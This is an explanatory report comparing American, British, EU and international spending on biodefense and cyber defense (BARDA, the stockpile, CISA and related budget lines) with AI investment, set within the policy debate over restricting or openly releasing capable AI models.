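# Public Spending on Biodefense and Cyber Defense Compared with AI Investment

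## What is being compared and why it matters

Biodefense and cyber defense are the main protections against two kinds of attack that advanced artificial intelligence could make easier. An AI system with strong skills in biology might help a novice produce a dangerous pathogen, and one with strong skills in programming might help a small group break into a power grid. Such systems are expensive to build at first, but their abilities tend to become cheap and widely available later. Governments pay for most of the protection against biological attack and part of the protection against cyberattack, while AI companies spend far more on building more capable systems. The comparison bears on whether governments and firms are spending enough on protection, and soon enough, in case dangerous abilities spread.

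### Why opponents in the AI debate can agree on defense

Much of the argument about AI misuse is between people who want to restrict access to the most dangerous models and people who want developers to stay free to release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone with enough hardware can download and run. *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, by the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, lays out the case for restriction in five steps. AI is getting better at coding and scientific research. At some point this will make catastrophic attacks much easier. Enough people would attempt such an attack. Society cannot reliably stop them, and a single success could kill thousands or millions. Therefore the only way to manage the risk is to prevent wide access to the models.

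She accepts the first four steps and rejects the last. She argues that staying at the frontier keeps getting more expensive, but reaching a fixed level of capability gets cheaper every year after someone first does it. The ability to help a novice make smallpox is a fixed level. She compares this to an imaginary world in which a bomb needs less and less uranium, until inspectors have to watch anyone who owns a large enough plot of soil. Restrictions in that world become more invasive and less effective.

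Toner points out that this argument for open weights leaves the original problem unsolved. If the models can help with mass-casualty attacks, evidence that restrictions will fail makes other protection more urgent. Supporters of restrictions and supporters of open release therefore both have reason to fund defense, since restrictions leak and attackers can download open models too. Brian Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, gives a reason that has little to do with either camp. He argues that a country that absorbs AI accidents and attacks with little loss keeps more of the technology's benefits, and could overtake a rival that reached advanced AI first.

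The sources disagree, however, on whether defense supplements restrictions or replaces them. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) calls adaptation a complement to limits on development and release, and defines it as reducing the expected harm from a given spread of a given capability. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI* (2025) likewise adds defensive AI as a third pillar beside export controls and ethical pledges. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export Control the Future* is closer to favoring replacement. It argues that hardening the systems people use matters more than keeping computing power from adversaries, and that relying too heavily on denying them that power weakens American security. Toner is somewhere in between. She favors short delays before open release and wants society to use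 the time.

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan make the fullest case for putting defense first in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that restrictions burden toolmakers for harms other people commit, tend to escalate as models improve, and depend on a single chokepoint that one cheaper training method could break. They concede that limiting access may help in the short run. A defender of restrictions can answer that defense may fail. Toner herself grants that the necessary changes may prove too hard, or that several threats may arrive at once.

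How much this dispute matters for budgets depends on how long restrictions hold. If defenses have to replace restrictions, they must work indefinitely against every attacker who can download a model. Restrictions that hold for a year or two reduce the number of attackers defenders face in that time and give them a deadline for building defenses.

### What counts as defense, and who pays for it

Biodefense is work to prevent, detect and respond to biological threats. Testing sewage for traces of a virus is an everyday example. *Budget Reform for Biodefense* (2018), by a panel of former US officials called the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, covers diseases that are released on purpose, escape by accident or arise naturally.

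A medical countermeasure is a vaccine, drug, test or device for use against a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear threat. The Congressional Research Service's *Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2024) mentions the smallpox vaccine in the Strategic National Stockpile, the federal reserve of emergency medical supplies. A more familiar example is a home COVID-19 test.

Cyber defense is work to prevent, detect and recover from attacks on computers and networks. Installing a browser update that closes a security hole is a small example.

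The smallpox vaccine shows why the state pays for most biodefense. Smallpox no longer circulates, so patients do not ask for the vaccine and pharmacies have no reason to stock it. Its value lies almost entirely in protecting against an attack that may never come, and a company that developed one at its own expense would have governments as its only serious customers. A dose is an ordinary product that one person uses up, but preventing an outbreak is what economists call a public good, because one person's safety takes nothing from anyone else's and nobody can exclude the people who did not pay. Each potential buyer can therefore wait for somebody else to buy, so a market left alone supplies too little. In the United States, the government acts as the buyer through the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which the 2006 preparedness law set up to handle the late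 development, manufacture and purchase of countermeasures.

Cyber defense works differently because much of the loss falls on whoever failed to prevent it. A bank with a hole in its software could lose its own money and customers, so it hires security staff without waiting for Congress. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan cite automated tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program large amounts of odd input until something breaks. For years, these tools have found flaws at a scale no human could match. Anyone can download them, and the cyber defense industry largely paid for them. The essay doesn't estimate how much of cyber defense as a whole is privately funded.

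Private incentives also leave some systems underprotected. A hospital that loses its records to an attacker harms patients who had no say in its security budget, and a small town's water utility may not be able to afford even one security specialist. Kapoor and Narayanan list schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies among the systems with too little defense today. Public money for cyber defense goes partly to the government's own networks and partly to filling these gaps. The main civilian agency for cyber defense in the United States is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

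### One dollar through the US budget

The best records of defensive spending are American, but they take some care to read because official documents call money "funding" at very different stages. Suppose a health agency wants one dollar for a new vaccine stockpile.

An agency first negotiates its funding request with the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that assembles the President's budget, and the President sends the result to Congress early in the legislative session. *Introduction to the Federal Budget Process* (Saturno, 2023) calls this budget "only a request", though it often influences what Congress decides. Biodefense requests are unusually scattered. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense complained in 2018 that departments asked for money separately, and that several congressional subcommittees then decided on their own portions without considering the total.

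The next step is authorization, a law that creates or continues a program and sets its terms. The law may name a sum, typically with the words "there is authorized to be appropriated", but for most programs of this kind that only permits funding. The Congressional Budget Office, which analyzes the budget for Congress, explains that the money has to come from a later law.

That later law, the appropriation, gives the agency budget authority, which is the legal power to commit federal funds. An authorized amount is weak evidence of what an agency can spend, because Congress can appropriate money without a current authorization, as it has for health preparedness. Many provisions of the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act, the law behind BARDA, expired in September 2023 or earlier, yet the Congressional Research Service found that Congress kept funding several of the programs in fiscal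 year 2024. *Twenty years of PAHPA* (Reiling, March 2026) still described the law's authorization as lapsed.

Once the agency has budget authority, it signs a contract with a vaccine maker. This creates an obligation, a legally binding commitment to pay. Agencies often have one to several years to make such commitments before the authority expires. The outlay comes last, when the government pays the bill.

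The amount appropriated in a year can differ considerably from the amount paid out. For a health bill unrelated to biodefense, the Congressional Budget Office assumed appropriations of about $80 million a year from 2026 to 2030 and estimated payments of $32 million in the first year, $66 million in the second, $76 million in the third and $78 million in each of the last two. If every year's money follows the same pattern, these figures imply that 40 cents of each dollar is spent in the first year, 42.5 cents in the second, 12.5 cents in the third and 2.5 cents in the fourth, while the remaining 2.5 cents is never spent. Programs differ a good deal in how quickly they spend, and a contract for a vaccine that does not yet exist could easily pay out more slowly.

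### Fiscal years, emergencies and stopgaps

The US government's fiscal year runs from 1 October to 30 September and is named for the year in which it ends, so fiscal year 2026 began in October 2025. It shares only nine months with calendar year 2026. If a company reports by calendar year, its "2026" figures therefore cover a different period from the government's.

Congress can also add money partway through a year with a supplemental appropriation. In 2020, it passed four laws that included supplemental funding in response to the coronavirus. Supplementals can make one year's funding look far higher than that of the years around it, so comparing corporate spending with a pandemic year gives a very different result from comparing it with an ordinary year.

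Delay is a more common problem. When Congress has not finished its twelve regular appropriation bills by 1 October, it can pass a continuing resolution, which usually continues funding at the previous year's level. For fiscal year 2027 it did so early, by 90 votes to 6 in the Senate and 370 to 48 in the House, according to Harvard University's *Congress Extends Government Funding Through December 11* (2026). The regular bills then stalled. By 30 November 2026, the House had passed three of the twelve, the Senate had passed none, and none had become law, according to the International Business Times UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline*.

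A stopgap funding bill holds totals flat and also restricts new work. The House Appropriations Committee's *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027 Section-by-Section Summary* lists standard clauses against new starts, including one that bars new or accelerated production at the Defense Department. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Continuing Appropriations for FY2026 (Division A of P.L. 119-37)* explains that such limits preserve Congress's freedom to decide on the full year later. Congress can write in exceptions, which budget staff call anomalies, but a program needs an influential sponsor to get one.

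Delays to new programs matter for defense against a fast-moving threat, and much of what AI might require would be new. Trapnell (2026) reported in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* that the White House had suggested another extension of stopgap funding, through 31 March 2027. If Congress agrees, a program due to start in fiscal year 2027 could lose half the year before it begins, unless it gets an exception.

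If Congress passes neither a regular spending bill nor a stopgap, funding lapses and agencies shut down part of their work. NerdWallet's *Lame-Duck Congress Faced With Averting Another Shutdown* reports 43 days of shutdown across the government in late 2025 and 76 days in 2026 at the Department of Homeland Security, which includes CISA.

### Company spending and the time available

The main figure for companies is capital expenditure, or capex, which is spending on lasting assets. For AI, these are mostly data centers, chips and power supply. Companies don't need Congress to approve this spending each year. Capex is a poor measure of spending on dangerous capabilities, because the same data center may train a model that finds security holes for both attackers and defenders, and may be used mostly for tasks unrelated to either.

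The time available for defense depends partly on the diffusion lag, the period between a capability's first appearance in a leading model and its appearance in a widely available one. Estimates vary with the definition of "widely available". Toner writes that a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. Kapoor and Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, put the gap between frontier and publicly available capabilities at a few months at most, but they count access through a company's paid service as well as open-weight models, so a model can count as public long before it can run on a laptop.

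Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period in which society can prepare. It overlaps with the diffusion lag but can start earlier, because people can begin work once they can clearly foresee a capability, even if no model has it yet. She thought this point had already arrived for models that help novices make known pathogens. Delaying wide release and forecasting specific dangers sooner both lengthen the buffer. She adds that many useful preparations, such as stockpiling masks or planning for recovery after a large cyberattack, don't involve AI.

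### Three questions that people often merge

Separate evidence is needed to show that the difference between AI investment and defense budgets is enormous, that defense needs more money, and that more money would protect us. Commentators who compare the two tend to move quickly from one claim to the next.

Budgets and company accounts are enough to measure the spending gap, provided the figures cover similar periods and similar stages of spending. But the size of the gap is little evidence of whether defense is adequate. A city spends far more on construction than on its fire brigade, and nobody can tell from that ratio whether the brigade is too small.

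How much defense society needs depends on how likely attacks are, how much damage they would do, and how much of that damage another dollar would prevent. AI companies' capital spending matters only to the extent that it changes one of these factors, for instance by making attacks easier or defensive software cheaper. A government could have enough defense while spending a tiny fraction of what AI companies spend, or could spend as much as they do and still be exposed because it bought the wrong things.

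A larger appropriation does not necessarily buy protection sooner. The money has to pass through the budget, then a contract, and then the slow work of developing a vaccine or replacing a hospital's old computers, all within the adaptation buffer. In the Congressional Budget Office's health example, 60 cents of each dollar were still unpaid after one year, which is already longer than the few months that Kapoor and Narayanan allow.

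## Budget records: public spending on biodefense

The White House budget office has counted about $11 billion a year in American biodefense funding. Health agencies put their own medical countermeasure work at $6.7 billion, and an academic count found $574 million for programs devoted solely to biodefense. The figures come from different years, but they differ mostly because of what each count included.

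### How the boundary changes the total

The $11 billion figure comes from the Office of Management and Budget's *Report to Congress on Biodefense Activities* (2023). Congress had ordered a yearly count of biodefense spending across the whole government, the kind of overview that the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense had found lacking in 2018. Budget staff asked departments to identify every program that advanced the goals of the 2018 National Biodefense Strategy, which covers natural and accidental outbreaks as well as attacks. Sixteen departments and agencies reported such programs.

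The President requested $11.27 billion for biodefense programs for fiscal year 2023, less than the $12.06 billion Congress had provided the year before. The health department accounted for 59% of the request and the Defense Department for 15%. The request also included $1.2 billion for the US Agency for International Development (since closed), $593 million for the Agriculture Department, and $59 million for NASA.

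Some of these programs are only partly devoted to biodefense, so the agency estimated a percentage and counted that share of the spending. For example, if a department judges that 30% of a $100 million laboratory program concerns dangerous pathogens, it adds $30 million to the total. An estimate of 60% would add twice as much. The budget office called its method "an initial approach" and promised to refine the estimates.

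The total covers ordinary yearly appropriations. It omits classified programs and the emergency money that Congress provided for COVID-19 in fiscal years 2020 and 2021. It also omits a five-year, $88.2 billion White House request for pandemic preparedness, which Congress never funded. The request was for mandatory funding, which a law provides outside the yearly appropriation bills. Counting it as spending, at an average of $17.6 billion a year, would more than double the annual total.

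The Office of Management and Budget gave several reasons for the $782 million fall between the two years. The 2022 figure included health services during the Omicron wave of COVID-19, some agencies had committed several years' money at once, and stockpile contracts come due at irregular intervals. A change of several percent from one year to the next may therefore not reflect a change in defenses.

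Changing definitions also complicate comparisons over longer periods. The budget office described its own categories as dated and overlapping, and planned to use a newer strategy's definitions in later counts. A later total could therefore rise or fall even if spending did not change.

Academic researchers had started counting biodefense spending much earlier, to follow the build-up after the anthrax letters of 2001. In *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2012–FY2013*, one of a series of such counts, Crystal Franco and Tara Kirk Sell counted $5.54 billion for civilian biodefense in the fiscal year 2013 budget. About a tenth of that, $574 million, was for programs whose only goal was biodefense. The remaining $4.97 billion or so was for programs that also had other goals, such as improving public health in general.

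Watson and Watson (2017), in *Funding and Organization of US Federal Health Security Programs*, use an even broader category, "health security", which covers major disasters and chemical, radiological and nuclear dangers as well as epidemics. The programs they describe range from preventing weapons proliferation to monitoring diseases that pass between animals and people. Total spending in this category could rise because of a hurricane program, even if biodefense spending did not.

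The $5.54 billion for 2013 and the $11 billion for 2023 are not directly comparable, so they do not show that biodefense spending doubled. The 2013 figure covers civilian programs, while the 2023 figure also includes the military. Inflation and different ways of treating programs with mixed purposes also affect the comparison.

A count of biodefense spending that leaves out general public health understates what the country could draw on in an emergency, because a state laboratory that tracks measles might also be among the first to notice an engineered virus. But that laboratory would exist even if nobody feared an attack, so its budget is weak evidence of how seriously the government takes the threat. A narrow count of dedicated biodefense programs is more useful for seeing whether officials are responding to a new threat, because ordinary changes in health spending can hide changes in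 the small dedicated part.

### Current American budget lines

The most detailed recent record is the *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026) from the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), the health department's preparedness office, which houses BARDA and the Strategic National Stockpile. The Enterprise (PHEMCE) coordinates countermeasure work between ASPR, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Food and Drug Administration. The document mainly sets out what the agencies estimate they will need, $66.9 billion over five years, but it also records that they had $6.7 billion for this work in fiscal year 2025.

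NIH had the largest part of that, $2.85 billion, for basic research and the early development of drugs and vaccines. BARDA had $2.15 billion, the stockpile $980 million, CDC about $440 million, and the Food and Drug Administration $261 million. By coincidence, the total is almost the same as the health department's share of the 2023 request as counted by the budget office, but the two figures cover different years and different work.

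PHEMCE covers more than biodefense, since it includes antidotes to chemical weapons and treatments for radiation sickness. But staff at the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR) also left out some biodefense work: the military's countermeasure programs, disease surveillance by the veterans' department and ASPR's own efforts to strengthen medical supply chains.

Research spending is the easiest part of the total to overstate. NIH's National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases has $6.59 billion for fiscal year 2026, but it also studies asthma and HIV. Counting its whole budget as biodefense would add more than twice what all of NIH attributed to PHEMCE the year before.

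The table below separates money Congress has provided from money that has only been proposed. The enacted amounts for fiscal year 2026 come from the statement accompanying that year's appropriations act, Public Law 119-75, as published by the Senate Appropriations Committee. The House proposals come from H.R. 9260, the health spending bill for fiscal year 2027, as printed after committee approval in June 2026. The government uses the Project BioShield fund to buy new countermeasures before the stockpile takes over their upkeep.

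| Budget line (millions of dollars) | Enacted | President's request | House committee bill, FY2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biodefense across 16 departments and agencies | 12,055 (FY2022) | 11,273 (FY2023) | – |
| Defense Department's part of that count | 1,315 (FY2022) | 1,720 (FY2023) | – |
| PHEMCE health agencies | about 6,700 (FY2025) | about 6,700 (FY2026) | – |
| BARDA | 1,050 (FY2026) | – | 1,060 |
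| Project BioShield | 850 (FY2026) | – | 880 |
| Pandemic influenza | 308 (FY2026) | – | 313 |
| BARDA, BioShield and pandemic influenza together | 2,208 (FY2026) | 1,783 (FY2026) | 2,253 |
| Strategic National Stockpile | 1,000 (FY2026) | 750 (FY2026) | 1,060 |
| CDC preparedness and response, including grants to states | 913 (FY2026) | – | – |

The rows overlap, so adding them up would count some dollars twice. For example, PHEMCE's total includes BARDA and the stockpile. Its entry for BARDA is also about twice BARDA's own appropriation, apparently because it includes BioShield and pandemic influenza. The table's combined row assumes this, and the sums closely fit that assumption.

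### Cuts and reversals in 2025 and 2026

The appropriations stayed fairly steady through 2025 and 2026, but some of the work they funded changed abruptly. On 5 August 2025, the health department announced that BARDA would wind down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. An mRNA vaccine gives the body genetic instructions for making a harmless piece of a virus. Developers can redesign this type of vaccine quickly once they know a new virus's genetic sequence.

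Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, argued that these vaccines protect poorly against respiratory infections such as COVID-19 and influenza. He said the department would move the money to vaccine types that keep working as viruses mutate. Critics replied that the country was giving up its fastest way to make a vaccine in a pandemic. The epidemiologist Michael Osterholm told the Associated Press that he had not seen a more dangerous decision in public health in 50 years.

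The two sides were partly talking about different situations. Kennedy's complaint concerns familiar viruses that keep changing, for which lasting protection matters a lot. With a new virus, natural or engineered, an imperfect vaccine that arrives months earlier could save far more people than a better one that arrives late. The critics seem to have the better argument about protection against a surprise attack, unless the replacement is just as fast.

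Appropriation totals do not show this change. Combined funding for BARDA, BioShield and pandemic influenza rose slightly, from about $2.15 billion in fiscal year 2025 to $2.21 billion in fiscal year 2026, over the same period in which the department abandoned the projects.

The White House also lost much of its biosecurity staff. Congress created an Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy there in 2022, but the second Trump administration left it largely empty. Gerald Parker, who led work on biosecurity and pandemics at the National Security Council, resigned in July 2025. The administration was shrinking the whole council at the time, and Marco Rubio, then its acting head as well as Secretary of State, described this as a return to the council's original purpose. Critics worried that no one at the White House could coordinate the departments in an outbreak. The salaries are tiny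 next to an $11 billion total, so the loss barely affects overall spending, even if the critics are right about its importance.

Biosecurity returned to the administration's agenda in the same month because of AI. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, warned that AI could give malicious people new ways to synthesize pathogens. It proposed that institutions with federal research funding buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers. The plan included no budget for this. Suppliers would do most of the screening, so even a successful policy might add almost nothing to recorded biodefense spending.

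The President's budget request for fiscal year 2026 would have kept total PHEMCE funding at $6.7 billion. It would have cut BARDA's group of programs by $365 million and the stockpile by $230 million, while raising NIH's part by $645 million. On paper, this favored early research over finished products. The NIH increase is odd because the same budget proposed cutting the agency as a whole by about 40%. It may partly reflect a change in which research NIH counted as countermeasure work.

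Congress rejected the cuts to development and purchasing. It gave BARDA, BioShield and pandemic influenza about $425 million more than the President had requested, and the stockpile $250 million more. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education*, the President signed the act on 3 February 2026, a third of the way through the fiscal year.

### Where fiscal year 2027 stands

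For fiscal year 2027, House appropriators proposed $3.31 billion for developing, buying and storing countermeasures, an increase of $105 million, or about 3%. More than half of the increase is for the stockpile. The House Appropriations Committee said the increase would strengthen biodefense. To support American manufacturers, the bill also bars ASPR from buying medical supplies from Chinese-owned companies unless it can't get them elsewhere.

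ASPR as a whole would nevertheless lose $44 million. The committee's bill would cut $237 million from the Hospital Preparedness Program, which helps hospitals get ready for disasters and epidemics (Rock-Torcivia, 2026, *House bill puts $48.8 billion toward biomedical research while cutting CDC*). The program would keep less than a quarter of the $307 million it has this year. The White House had already proposed ending it in the 2026 request, arguing that states should pay for hospital preparedness themselves.

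Outbreak prevention is a public good among states as well, although states run much of the health system and some would no doubt pay. Drugs in a federal warehouse also protect nobody until a hospital or clinic gives them to patients, and the bill would fund more drugs while cutting support for the people who administer them.

The committee would also give CDC $184 million more for readiness and emerging threats, while cutting its total budget by $1 billion, to $8.1 billion. A further $75 million at ASPR would go to developing, making and buying countermeasures, and could pay for building or renovating private factories. Robert Aderholt, who chairs the subcommittee responsible, said the bill directs money to "core functions" such as biomedical research and biodefense. The full committee approved it 34 to 28, along party lines.

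The Alliance for Biosecurity (2026), a coalition of drug companies and laboratories, asked for $4.4 billion, a third more than the House committee offered: $1.4 billion for BARDA, $1 billion for BioShield, $410 million for pandemic influenza and $1.588 billion for the stockpile. It argues that companies need predictable federal funding to share the risk of developing countermeasures. Its members stand to receive much of this money, though they are right that they have few other customers.

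In a June article, Rock-Torcivia expected the Senate's version in the summer, but the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) did not release its last five bills, including the one for health, until 16 November. The health bill also covers labor and education, and the two chambers are far apart on its total. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education* gives $209.9 billion in base discretionary funding, while the House committee's allocation was $189.3 billion. Funding for countermeasures is a small part of that negotiation and probably won't be settled until the negotiation ends.

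As of early December 2026, the stopgap still funds biodefense programs at roughly their 2026 level. The House committee's increases and its hospital cut are still proposals. A longer stopgap could delay the $75 million manufacturing effort in particular.

### Britain, the European Union and the international funds

Figures outside the United States are less detailed and even harder to compare. The United Kingdom's 2023 *Biological Security Strategy* put the government's spending at about £1.5 billion a year. In June 2025, the government announced a further £1 billion for a National Biosecurity Centre at Weybridge, where it has its main animal disease laboratory. That money is for construction over many years, so it does not belong in a single year's total.

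In the European Union, the Health Emergency Preparedness and Response Authority develops and buys medical countermeasures. The European Commission set it up in 2021 and planned a budget of €6 billion for 2022 to 2027, or about €1 billion a year. National governments run most of Europe's health systems and budget separately for epidemics, so this is only part of what Europe spends.

Two international funds pay for work that individual countries tend to neglect. The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank hosts, helps poorer countries build laboratories, track diseases and train health workers. It awarded $885 million in its first two rounds of grants, in 2023 and 2024. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) finances vaccines against diseases that could cause epidemics. Its plan for 2022 to 2026 called for $3.5 billion, or $700 million a year, from governments and foundations.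 That was a fundraising goal, so it is weaker evidence of actual spending than the Pandemic Fund's grant total.

The United States contributes to CEPI through the State Department's global health budget. *Senate Committee on Appropriations Releases FY 2027 Department of State, Foreign Operations* (2026), by the American health policy organization KFF, lists $9.7 billion for the department's global health programs in the Senate bill, compared with $8.8 billion in the House bill and $9.4 billion in 2026. Most of this money is for long-standing diseases such as HIV and malaria rather than biodefense. The Senate's entire increase is for the Global Fund, which fights HIV, malaria and tuberculosis.

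According to KFF, the Senate bill would also give CEPI one year to commit its money, while most other global health programs would have two and the HIV program five. Developing a vaccine usually takes much longer than a year, so a funder like CEPI has to make commitments that last longer than those it receives.

### What budget records cannot show

Budgets show what governments planned to buy, which is only loosely related to how ready they are. BARDA's support had led to 110 approvals, licenses and clearances for countermeasures by March 2026, up from 86 in January 2024. But an approved drug still has to be in stock, and ASPR concedes that the stockpile's budget has not kept up with the cost of everything PHEMCE wants it to hold. The stockpile has taken over two products from BioShield and may take over as many as eleven more by fiscal year 2029. If it can't afford them and there are no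 other buyers, manufacturers may stop making them, and the government would lose products it paid to develop.

Medicines also expire, so part of each year's stockpile money replaces old supplies, and the same appropriation adds less new protection as the stockpile grows. The PHEMCE figures leave out most of the cost of getting medicines from the warehouse to patients. ASPR says future editions may include the country's readiness to receive and use the medicines.

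The budget records have gaps. The law requires ASPR to update its five-year countermeasure budget every March, but no edition appeared between March 2024 and July 2026. The budget office's 2023 count listed $2.9 billion of the $11.27 billion total, about a quarter, as "Not Categorized". The summary of that count puts about 90% of the requested money under preparedness, response, or surveillance and detection, but the detailed figures match that share only if the uncategorized money is excluded. Otherwise, the share is 68%.

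Spending on engineered threats is nearly impossible to identify. The budget office sorted programs by function, such as preparedness or recovery, and none of its eight functions separates natural diseases from engineered ones. The closest is bioforensics and attribution, which means tracing where a pathogen came from and who made it, and matters most after an attack or a laboratory accident. The budget office lists no amount for this function. The work surely exists, and its funding may be in the uncategorized $2.9 billion.

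The 2026 appropriations have the same weakness. Congress told BARDA to support countermeasures against "Disease X", meaning an unknown virus that could cause a pandemic, and against whole families of viruses. This may be some of the budget's most relevant work for preparing for a new pathogen, but the final funding table has no separate line for it. The table's only ASPR line with "biodefense" in its name, "Pandemic Preparedness and Biodefense", is for $10 million.

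Dedicated biodefense money can also go toward the wrong threat. An anthrax vaccine is almost purely biodefense, but it would do nothing against an engineered virus. A general method for making vaccines quickly might help a great deal, though it would be classed as serving several purposes. Some of the $574 million that Franco and Sell classed as biodefense alone was probably for familiar weapons like anthrax, and some of the best protection against a new weapon may have been in the other $4.97 billion.

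## Budget records: public spending on cyber defense

The boundaries of American cyber budgets are as unclear as those of biodefense budgets, and some of the money pays for attacks rather than defense. Depending on what the budget includes, the yearly figure can be about $100 million (grants to states), $2.6 billion, $12.5 billion or $15 billion (the military).

### Four meanings of "cyber budget"

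FedScoop, a news site about federal technology, puts civilian agencies' cybersecurity funding at about $12.5 billion in fiscal year 2026 and the President's request for 2027 at $12.2 billion. The money is for protecting the agencies' own computers, such as those that handle tax records and benefit payments, so a town's water utility gains little from it.

Civilian agencies' cybersecurity budgets grew for several years and have now leveled off. GovWin IQ's *Civilian Agency Cybersecurity Budgets are a Mixed Bag for FY 2026*, an analysis for government contractors, gives estimates of $11.3 billion for 2023, $11.8 billion for 2024 and $12.6 billion for 2025. The 2027 request is about 3% below the 2025 estimate before adjusting for inflation, although civilian agencies' total technology spending would be slightly higher than in 2025.

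CISA's budget is much smaller, at $2.6 billion in fiscal year 2026. It mainly helps civilian agencies, and outsiders such as utilities, hospitals and state governments, defend their networks. It also does work that has little to do with computers, such as advising on bomb threats. Because CISA is part of a civilian department, much of its budget is probably already included in the $12.5 billion, so adding the two figures would count that money twice.

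The Defense Department requested about $15.1 billion for "cyberspace activities" in fiscal year 2026. Roughly half of the previous year's cyberspace request was for securing the military's own systems, and most of the rest was for offensive and defensive operations. The intelligence agencies' cyber budgets are secret.

Not all of this spending should count as defense, because offensive work can leave the public less safe. In 2017, North Korean hackers used a leaked National Security Agency attack tool in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. Military spending also doesn't protect most civilian networks. Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council, who used to work on cyber policy at the Pentagon, told McKay (2026), in *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?*, that many people wrongly believed the military was responsible for defending all American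 networks, a job that went largely to CISA.

The smallest budget is for state and local cybersecurity grants. In 2021, Congress provided $1 billion for them over four years, including $100 million for the last year, fiscal year 2025. The spending agreement for 2026 extended the grant program, according to CyberScoop's *Congressional appropriators move to extend information-sharing law, fund CISA*. The extension did not necessarily bring new money.

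| What the money is for | Latest figure | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian agencies' cybersecurity | $12.2 billion | FY2027 request (about $12.5 billion in FY2026) |
| CISA, all functions | $2.6 billion | FY2026 appropriation ($2.49 billion requested for FY2027) |
| Defense Department, including offensive work | about $15.1 billion | FY2026 request |
| State and local cyber grants | $100 million | FY2025, last year of the original funding |

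None of these figures includes what private companies spend on their own security. The public money most relevant to a small utility or a county hospital is the part of CISA's budget that helps outside organizations and the grants.

### CISA's funding and the three sizes of one cut

CISA's budget was about $2.88 billion in fiscal year 2025. For 2026, the President requested $2.38 billion. Congress settled on $2.6 billion, which was $268 million less than the year before and $227 million more than the request, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *Homeland Security*.

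Negotiators had agreed on that amount by January 2026, but a dispute over immigration enforcement held up the bill until 30 April, seven months into the fiscal year. The dispute delayed money for cyber defense only because the same bill funded the rest of the Department of Homeland Security.

The President sent Congress his 2027 budget on 3 April, while the 2026 spending bill was still stalled. Without a final 2026 figure, the proposed cut to CISA had to be calculated from other baselines, which is one reason the press has reported it as $707 million, $386 million and $361 million. The Office of Management and Budget's *Budget of the U.S. Government* used the annual rate of the last stopgap funding bill. The Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis* (2026) used the 2025 level and found a cut of $386 million, or 13.4%.

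The other two figures come from the administration's documents. CyberScoop's *Trump budget proposal would cut hundreds of millions more from CISA* (2026) found a proposed cut of $707 million in the budget summary and $361 million in another budget document, and suggested that the two cuts might be measured from different baselines. The department did not immediately clarify.

Different starting points easily explain the $25 million difference between $386 million and $361 million, but they explain the $707 million figure less convincingly. Adding a $707 million cut back to the $2.49 billion request gives a starting budget of about $3.2 billion, well above CISA's 2025 budget. The summary may have added up the reductions without subtracting increases elsewhere in the agency.

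The 2026 appropriation has since become law, which allows a more useful comparison.

| Starting point | CISA's budget then | Change in the FY2027 request |
|---|---|---|
| FY2025 funding | about $2.88 billion | –$386 million |
| President's FY2026 request | about $2.38 billion | +$109 million |
| FY2026 appropriation | about $2.61 billion | about –$115 million |

The proposed cut from the 2026 appropriation is only 4% to 5%, but the effect on cyber defense is larger than the totals show. Mullin and Edgar (2026), in *A Review of the Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*, told Congress on behalf of the department that CISA would also take over many functions of the Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office. These include BioWatch, which samples city air for biological agents. Counting CISA's whole budget as cyber defense would therefore include some biodefense. Most of the $44 million requested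 for CISA research is for work transferred from that office.

### What Congress has done for 2027

The House Appropriations Committee approved its Homeland Security bill in June 2026. Ed Case, a Democrat on the subcommittee that wrote it, voted against it and said it would cut CISA by roughly 10%, according to Maui Now's *Case votes against DHS spending bill, cites cuts to cybersecurity, TSA* (2026). If he was measuring from the 2026 appropriation, CISA would get about $2.35 billion, less than the President requested. The committee's *FY27 Homeland Security Subcommittee Bill Summary* also lists $100 million from earlier appropriations to sustain CISA's core work, which would partly offset the cut, though that money can be used only once.

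The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published its own Homeland Security bill on 12 November. By mid-November its chair, Susan Collins, had not announced whether or when the committee would debate its bills, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026).

As of early December, the stopgap is therefore funding CISA at roughly its 2026 level. That rate is higher than the President's request and probably higher than the House committee's bill. But the stopgap delays the increases the President requested for some programs, such as $66 million more to buy tools that monitor federal networks.

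### Lost staff and the hiring drive

CISA's workforce shrank much faster than its budget. About 1,000 people, nearly a third of the staff, left in the first months of President Trump's second term, including around 600 who took a buyout. IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left* adds that more than a third of the staff had left by the end of 2025 and that the department reportedly moved some staff to immigration enforcement. CISA's funding for fiscal year 2025 does not reflect these changes.

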